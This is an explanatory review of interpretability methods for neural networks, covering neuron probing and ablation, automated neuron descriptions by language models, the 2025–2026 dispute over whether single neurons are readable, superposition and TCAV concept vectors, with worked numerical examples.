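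Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this check mixes up the quality of the probe with the quality of the neuron ranking, so a good probe can make a bad ranking look good. In some of their 156 experiments on a multilingual version of BERT, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen neurons than another did with its own top-ranked ones. The better probe did this partly by memorizing which words had which label.

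They also showed that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. To test this, they changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons and looked at which word the model then predicted. A successful change would turn "makes" into "made" and not into "prepared". Setting neurons to zero was nearly useless for this purpose. In most experiments, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in an early layer without affecting the predictions at all. It worked better to shift each neuron toward its average value for the other category:

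h ← h + α(q′ − q)

where q and q′ are the neuron's average activations for, say, masculine and feminine words, and α is larger for neurons nearer the top of the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons in this way, 37% of the Spanish words they tested changed gender and otherwise stayed the same, and another 12% of the predictions were wrong in some other way. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking changed the gender of none.

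The probe that usually read a property best was worse at picking out neurons that the model used. The most effective ranking for changing the output compared each neuron's average activation between categories, without using a probe. Ablation alone can also mislead, since in the Spanish experiment it would have suggested that the model ignored those 50 neurons.

In 2022, the superposition hypothesis gave researchers a theoretical reason to expect single neurons to be hard to interpret. If several features share a neuron, the examples that activate it most strongly will depend on which of those features are common in the dataset, and no single label will be right. It would then make more sense to find the features first and label those. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and it doesn't imply that every neuron is unreadable. For example, *Decomposing Attention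 To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports a neuron in a small version of GPT-2 that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

### One model explains another

Reading neurons by hand is also slow, and large models have hundreds of thousands of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Network dissection had also labelled neurons automatically, but only from a fixed list of concepts, whereas GPT-4 could write any phrase. The procedure has four steps:

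1. **Collect.** Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and record the neuron's activation at every token. Keep the five excerpts with the highest activations.
2. **Explain.** Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens and activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 only the description and some new excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
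4. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron really responds to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday":

| | See | you | Wednesday | or | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation, a | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation, s | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The score is

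r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages, here 2 and 4. The top of the fraction is 8 + 8 + 48 + 8 − 12 = 60. The two sums under the root are 80 and 120, so r = 60/√9,600 ≈ 0.61. A perfect simulation would score 1, and one unrelated to the neuron would score about 0. Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 5 wherever GPT-4 predicted 10 would give the same score.

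Bills and colleagues also tried a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in their course notes. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how much the model's predictions change:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

A score of 1 means the model behaves the same with the simulation as with the real neuron, and 0 means the simulation is no better than a constant. This test took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. People also tended to prefer the explanations that scored well.

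Most of the scores were low, with an average of about 0.15. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Explanations were worse for later layers and much worse for larger models. More capable explainer models wrote better explanations, but even GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did.

The team also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. Some of this gain was guaranteed, because the procedure optimizes the same score used to evaluate it. Still, the result suggested that the neurons' low scores weren't entirely due to GPT-4's limitations,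 and that some directions in the network were easier to describe than neurons.

### Do the explanations hold up?

Even the best scores turned out to be unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in the released data that scored at least 0.8, a group that made up 0.6% of the total. For each explanation, they wrote sentences containing words it covered and searched a large collection of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the words the explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another.

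The scoring procedure can miss such errors. It used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. In the example above, the score would be 1 instead of 0.61 if the excerpt didn't mention Thursday. The five strongest excerpts won't reveal the error, because the neuron doesn't respond to "Thursday". If 1% of ordinary excerpts contain the word, there is about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one of the five random excerpts does.

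Huang and colleagues applied a strict standard. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while OpenAI had only claimed that the best explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest responses. An explanation could be right about the strongest responses and still fail the test. But anyone who reads the label "days of the week" will expect the neuron to respond to all seven days, including Thursday.

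Their second test used activation patching to check whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way the explanations suggested. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model predicts 2001. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The team designed similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. For each task, they patched a growing share of the neurons in a layer and chose which to patch first in three ways: by GPT-4's explanations, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activations tracked the relevant words.

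Neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect than either. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Choosing neurons by their explanations therefore mostly missed the groups that mattered. The team also found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer, and concluded that single neurons are not the best units for studying causes.

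These results make the explanations a poor guide to which neurons to edit. They don't show that the explanations are wrong about what activates a neuron, which is all the method set out to describe. OpenAI had listed this narrow scope as a limitation, giving the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences.

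Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary language is precise enough for these explanations, more than 30% of which contained the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. They suggested that a programming language might be a better medium.

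### Better explainers, and a new use for the procedure

Later researchers kept the procedure but refined parts of it. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text and a short list of the words that activated the neuron most, which cut the prompt's length by more than half. The change raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Randomly chosen neurons still scored only about 0.12 with GPT-4, so the original prompt had not been the main cause of the low scores.

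Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made larger changes in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Working at Transluce, a research organisation, they described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that scored best. For one neuron, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The team then trained the explainer to write more descriptions like the highest-scoring ones, and trained a small model to simulate neurons cheaply. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

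On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and those of a human expert scored 0.55. The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, which might have favoured them, but they also scored higher with a simulator that had no such training (0.38 against 0.34). Because the score for the same descriptions depends so much on the simulator, the 0.61 is not directly comparable with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. Choi and colleagues also note that they scored the descriptions mainly on the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. The descriptions may not cover weaker activations, which can also affect the model's behaviour.

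By then, much of the field had moved on to sparse autoencoders and was using the procedure on them. A sparse autoencoder produces many unlabelled features, and labelling them is the same task as labelling neurons. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools, adapted the method and estimated that it could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

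Later tools still use parts of OpenAI's automated explanation method. Neuronpedia, a website that began as a game in which people labelled the neurons of a small GPT-2, now mainly lists sparse autoencoders. It labels one GPT-2 feature "references to puzzles in various contexts" and names the method that produced the label as "oai_token-act-pair", OpenAI's original format of tokens and activations. The site has also used this format for features of Llama-3.1-8B. A more recent simulator from Transluce still scores descriptions of features by the correlation between simulated and real activations.

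The choice of explainer has changed more. Bills and colleagues had a large model explain a small one, assuming that more capable models would give better explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trained models to describe their own features, and found that a model described its own features better than other models could, including more capable ones. Critics also objected that a label covers only what activates a feature, so some researchers now describe the feature's effects as well, for example by finding which words become more likely when they increase its activation.

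## The dispute since 2025 over whether neurons are readable

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because most researchers believed that single neurons in language models were too tangled to read. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. The dispute mixes three questions: whether a neuron has a single function that a person could describe, whether a few neurons are enough to produce the model's output for a given input, and whether describing the neurons would explain the model as a whole. The answers can differ, since a neuron could have a clear function even if the model needs 200,000 other neurons to predict the next word.

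### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons make good building blocks for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, as in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM study, but the model was Llama 3.1 8B, with its hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons. They searched for a circuit in four steps:

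1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. For each pair, calculate m, the model's score for the correct verb form ("are") minus its score for the wrong one ("is").
3. Give each neuron an attribution, (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a, where a and a′ are its activations for the original opening and the altered one.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest attributions.

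To test a circuit, they took 40 new pairs and fixed every MLP neuron outside the circuit at its average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from the model with all these neurons at their averages. If m_full is 4, m_none is 0 and the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. A circuit could score well here even if the model had a second way of choosing the verb, as the LSTM did for short sentences. So the team also did the reverse: they fixed only the circuit's neurons at their averages and checked that the same fraction fell close to 0.

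A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, matching SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAE features for two reasons. They used the output of each MLP layer, the vector it adds to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Circuits built from the layer's hidden values instead were about 100 times smaller. The comparisons also ranked neurons with integrated gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching to RelP, a relevance-based attribution method that needs only one backward pass. Neurons also have one advantage over SAE features, which only approximate the model's activations and leave the rest unexplained.

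The agreement test only involved a choice between two verb forms and held every other neuron at a typical value, so 200 neurons couldn't have produced the whole sentence. The team therefore also tried questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. This is a notable exception to the results of Huang and colleagues, who had found no task in which patching one neuron changed the answer. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably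 complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The cat, the car and the letter V

Nick Cammarata's 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the dispute to a much wider audience in October 2026. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons. He argues that he and others misread the evidence that first persuaded researchers of superposition.

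Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If he is right, the neuron detects only one feature, and people missed it because they described the objects instead of the shape. This explanation can be tested, which matters because it's easy to find something that two pictures share after the fact. A bare V should activate the neuron, and a cat or a car seen from an angle that hides the V should not.

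Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons and that later neurons recovered it from the combination. He now reports that no later neuron does so and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

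His third piece of evidence is a new version of the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which he now blames on faults in the architecture and on weak tools. After he added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would instead expect neurons in small networks to combine unrelated things.

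This is good evidence that an image classifier can work well without arbitrary mixtures, but "easy to interpret" is a judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most of the sentences that activated random directions in BERT, so the percentage rated easy to interpret is more informative when compared with the percentage for random directions. The original architecture still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it.

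He attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history connects the patterns, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, the combination of patterns would reveal almost nothing about the features.

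### What counts as one job

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. The researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. With ReLU, activations can't be negative, but many current models compute two numbers for each neuron, g and u, and multiply them:

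activation = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if u is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two signs push the model in opposite directions. Counting poles makes sense for such neurons, but it also makes the figure more favourable. If a neuron responded positively to contracts and negatively to recipes, the audit would count two poles with one job each, whereas a count of whole neurons would find one neuron with two jobs.

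The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one job if the threshold is high, but if it is low, the number depends on whether "the *Titanic* and things associated with it" counts as one job or several. For strong activations in the smaller samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

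Errors in the audit can also make neurons seem less readable than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool processed only the preceding text and so missed the connection. Cammarata regards the 90% as a rough guide and calls the essay a working hypothesis. He contrasts the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's earlier project found interpretable by its most generous measure. However, the model, the tools and the definition have all changed since then, so the difference doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

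A neuron can look simpler when judged by what it contributes to the output instead of by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still play unrelated roles in different texts.

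In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied both what activates neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and what those neurons do. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

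AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model, given only the description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom contains the cases that expose a bad label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" that doesn't activate on Thursday could pass it. Two other results are stronger evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Replacing the model's activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that it could have undone. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. But the descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, and are less precise for weaker ones.

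Another recent test was less favourable to ordinary neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a model designed to limit how many neurons are active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, then used only the descriptions to predict which of 20 new examples would activate each one. It was right 86.6% of the time, which was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss. That implies an accuracy of about 61% for ordinary neurons, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The result suggests that ordinary training leaves neurons less readable than they could be. GPT-4o-mini's limits may also help explain the low score, since it was an old and small model by then and couldn't run experiments as Goodfire's agents did.

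### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges and colleagues also tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs at once. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that a layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts and a small module, the router, sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, rose by just 2.9%.

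An average like this can hide serious damage to rare abilities, as overall accuracy did when Zhou and colleagues removed a bed neuron from an image classifier. Goodfire's result shows that most activations contribute little to most predictions, but some of the discarded activations may matter a great deal in unusual cases.

All of these sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group called inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether they held elsewhere by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

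In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families showed smaller increases:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
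|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also questioned the figure of 7.8%. Goodfire had left one "shared" expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If the researchers ranked all the active neurons together instead, it needed 12%.

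The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only tokens about cooking to an expert, that expert's neurons will respond only to cooking, even if they would respond to many other topics given the chance. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering program, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on a token's identity.

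The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that a model relies on a minority of its neurons for each token. The rising number makes it harder to explain a prediction completely, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions, even if every one is accurate. Neither result is evidence for or against Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

A few neurons can be enough to control one choice in a model that needs many thousands for the rest of its predictions, so the 286,000 neurons in Gemma also don't contradict the 200 that Arora and colleagues found in Llama. The Llama circuit only had to preserve the preference for one verb form over another, while the other neurons stayed at their average values. The Gemma test set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before.

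### Superposition between the neurons

Even if MLP neurons are readable, superposition could occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The residual stream needs compression much more because it has to carry information between all the layers in a limited number of dimensions. Compressing the neurons too would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into active components found fewer components than neurons in the MLP layers.

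These arguments are mostly theoretical, but one apparent counterexample to them has weakened. A small artificial network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would have required superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this result to an unintended mixing of the inputs. Without the mixing, the network did no better than would be expected if it computed only 50 of the functions.

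If Linsefors is right, two results that seem to conflict could both be correct. An SAE trained on the residual stream could separate features that overlap, while an SAE trained on MLP neurons might have little overlap to separate.

Even if individual neurons were readable, superposition in the residual stream would make the connections between them hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but they also describe a problem that would remain if every unit were perfectly readable. Units pass signals through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep all the signals apart, so two unrelated units can have a strong connection in the weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the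 features were never active together. Someone reading the model from its weights might mistake such a connection for part of the computation.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

In the two-pixel network, one neuron detects edges and the other brightness, but calculating the score also requires their output weights, 2 and 1. Similarly, describing every neuron in a language model wouldn't explain how they work together. Much of the criticism of Cammarata's essay concerns this gap.

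*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, paraphrases three of the critics. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and says the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture.

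Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable estimates, because understanding how a model works requires much more than describing what each neuron does. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's remark fits the essay better than it fits the companion paper, which includes causal tests.

The most direct attempt to measure how much neurons explain also comes from Goodfire. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and looked for groups of neurons that often had high attributions together. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group counted as an explanation for some of the model's layers if it passed three tests. Removing the group had to change the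 prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also had to change it substantially, which showed that the layers mattered to the prediction. Keeping the group while removing nearly all the other neurons had to leave the prediction mostly intact.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means the predicted probabilities stay the same. Four other neurons are "always on", meaning they rank among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts. Keeping only these four and the six, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a test that removed neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

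The method found thousands of groups of neurons for tasks such as closing brackets, copying names and multiplying numbers. But groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve of the model's 32 layers for 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues think the unexplained prompts may involve computations that small groups of neurons don't perform, but acknowledge that their search may have missed some groups.

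Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs, and averages over ordinary text give little information about those. In a reply to Goodfire titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum contributor testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the company used and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A description that works on web pages may fail on these, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues' labels changed from one collection of text to another.

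Neurons can be useful without explaining the whole model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, tests them as tools that need no extra training. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

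## TCAV and concept activation vectors

TCAV starts with a concept, such as stripes, and looks for a direction in the network's activations that represents it, whereas studies of single neurons usually start with a neuron and look for a concept that fits it. The concept can involve many neurons and needn't be one of the classifier's own labels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, offered the method as an alternative to saliency maps, which don't let users choose which concept to test.

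### From examples to a score

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer, f(x).
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept examples.
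4. Take images of the class in question, such as zebras. For each image x, calculate the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where h is the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations into the class score. S(x) is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, with activations a and b, and the line 3a + 4b = 12 separates the striped images from the random ones. The vector (3, 4) is at right angles to this line, and shortening it to length 1 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the rest of the network calculates

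zebra score = 3 × max(0, a − 1) − 2 × max(0, b − 2)

| Zebra image | Activations (a, b) | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (0, 4) | (0, −2) | −1.6 |

For the third image, S is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of each derivative affects the score, so the third image counts as much as the first. The score also depends on the ReLUs after the layer. If the rest of the network were linear, every image would have the same gradient, and the score for a single CAV could only be 0 or 1, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability*.

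Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. A different batch of random images can also change the result. If a new batch tilts the CAV in the example to (0.5, 0.87), S becomes −0.24 for the third and fourth images and the TCAV score falls to 0.4, so stripes would seem to count against "zebra".

Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, the value they expected from a meaningless direction. In one layer of an image classifier, dots got a high score for "zebra" but failed this test. But passing the test doesn't show that a concept matters much. If scores typically varied by 0.2 between runs, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs would pass.

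### Zebras, captions and eye disease

Many results for the classifiers GoogLeNet (Inception V1) and Inception V3 were unsurprising. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Other results pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognize gender. For "dumbbell", arms mattered more than the other concepts tested, which agreed with an earlier synthetic picture that showed an arm holding a dumbbell.

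None of these cases had a known right answer, so Kim and colleagues created one that did. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a dataset with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on captions would do badly. All four had relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but how much they relied on it for cucumbers varied with how often the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

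The team also showed 50 people saliency maps for these networks, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against relying on such maps, but the comparison favours TCAV because the researchers already knew that captions might matter and gave TCAV examples of them. A user who hadn't thought of captions would learn nothing about them from TCAV, whereas a saliency map might highlight the text.

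The medical test used a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors use for that diagnosis and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a sign more typical of level 2, and the classifier often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1.

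### When a CAV doesn't match its label

The random images are one source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But the TCAV score can remain unstable, because a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of an image's derivative when it is close to zero. Averaging the score over more runs helps. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier work in which different collections of concept images gave very different CAVs for the same concept.

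Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, to measure other problems. They chose which combinations appeared and defined the classes, so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

Different layers can give contradictory answers. For the class "solid red squares", crosses seemed to count in favour in one layer and against in the next, although the linear classifiers could recognize shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. To find out how common this was, the researchers calculated

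consistency = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers in which the concept's score was above that of random CAVs. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on an ImageNet classifier, so the layers usually agreed. But for 23% of the combinations of concept and class on Elements, and 14% on ImageNet, it was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others. Someone who tests a single layer can't tell whether this has happened.

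A CAV can also pick up a second concept that tends to appear with the first. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. Red then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour had nothing to do with the class. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it was probably not relying on red. Instead, the CAV for red partly represented triangles. Similarly, if all the concept examples show stripes on the left of the image, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used this effect to test whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears.

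Their most worrying example was a melanoma classifier, because its results looked reasonable. Irregular features of a mole got high scores for "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect, and the results were consistent across most layers. But when the researchers trained CAVs for medical concepts against random images, the linear classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time, so the CAVs barely captured the concepts. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they replaced the random images with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was then more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, probably because they shared the same negative examples. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores. A significance test can't detect this problem, because a CAV can have a consistent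 effect on the output and still represent the wrong thing.

They recommend testing several layers, checking that related concepts are as similar as expected, and mapping which parts of the image contribute to a CAV. They also advise checking how accurately the linear classifier recognizes the concept in new images.

These checks don't show whether TCAV finds the concepts that a medical classifier actually uses. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each, such as pigmentation, after balancing the training images so that other features wouldn't predict the label. TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 16. It failed for all four vision transformers but only one of the twelve convolutional networks. The version of TCAV in Captum,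 a software library, failed on all three classifiers they tried, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1.

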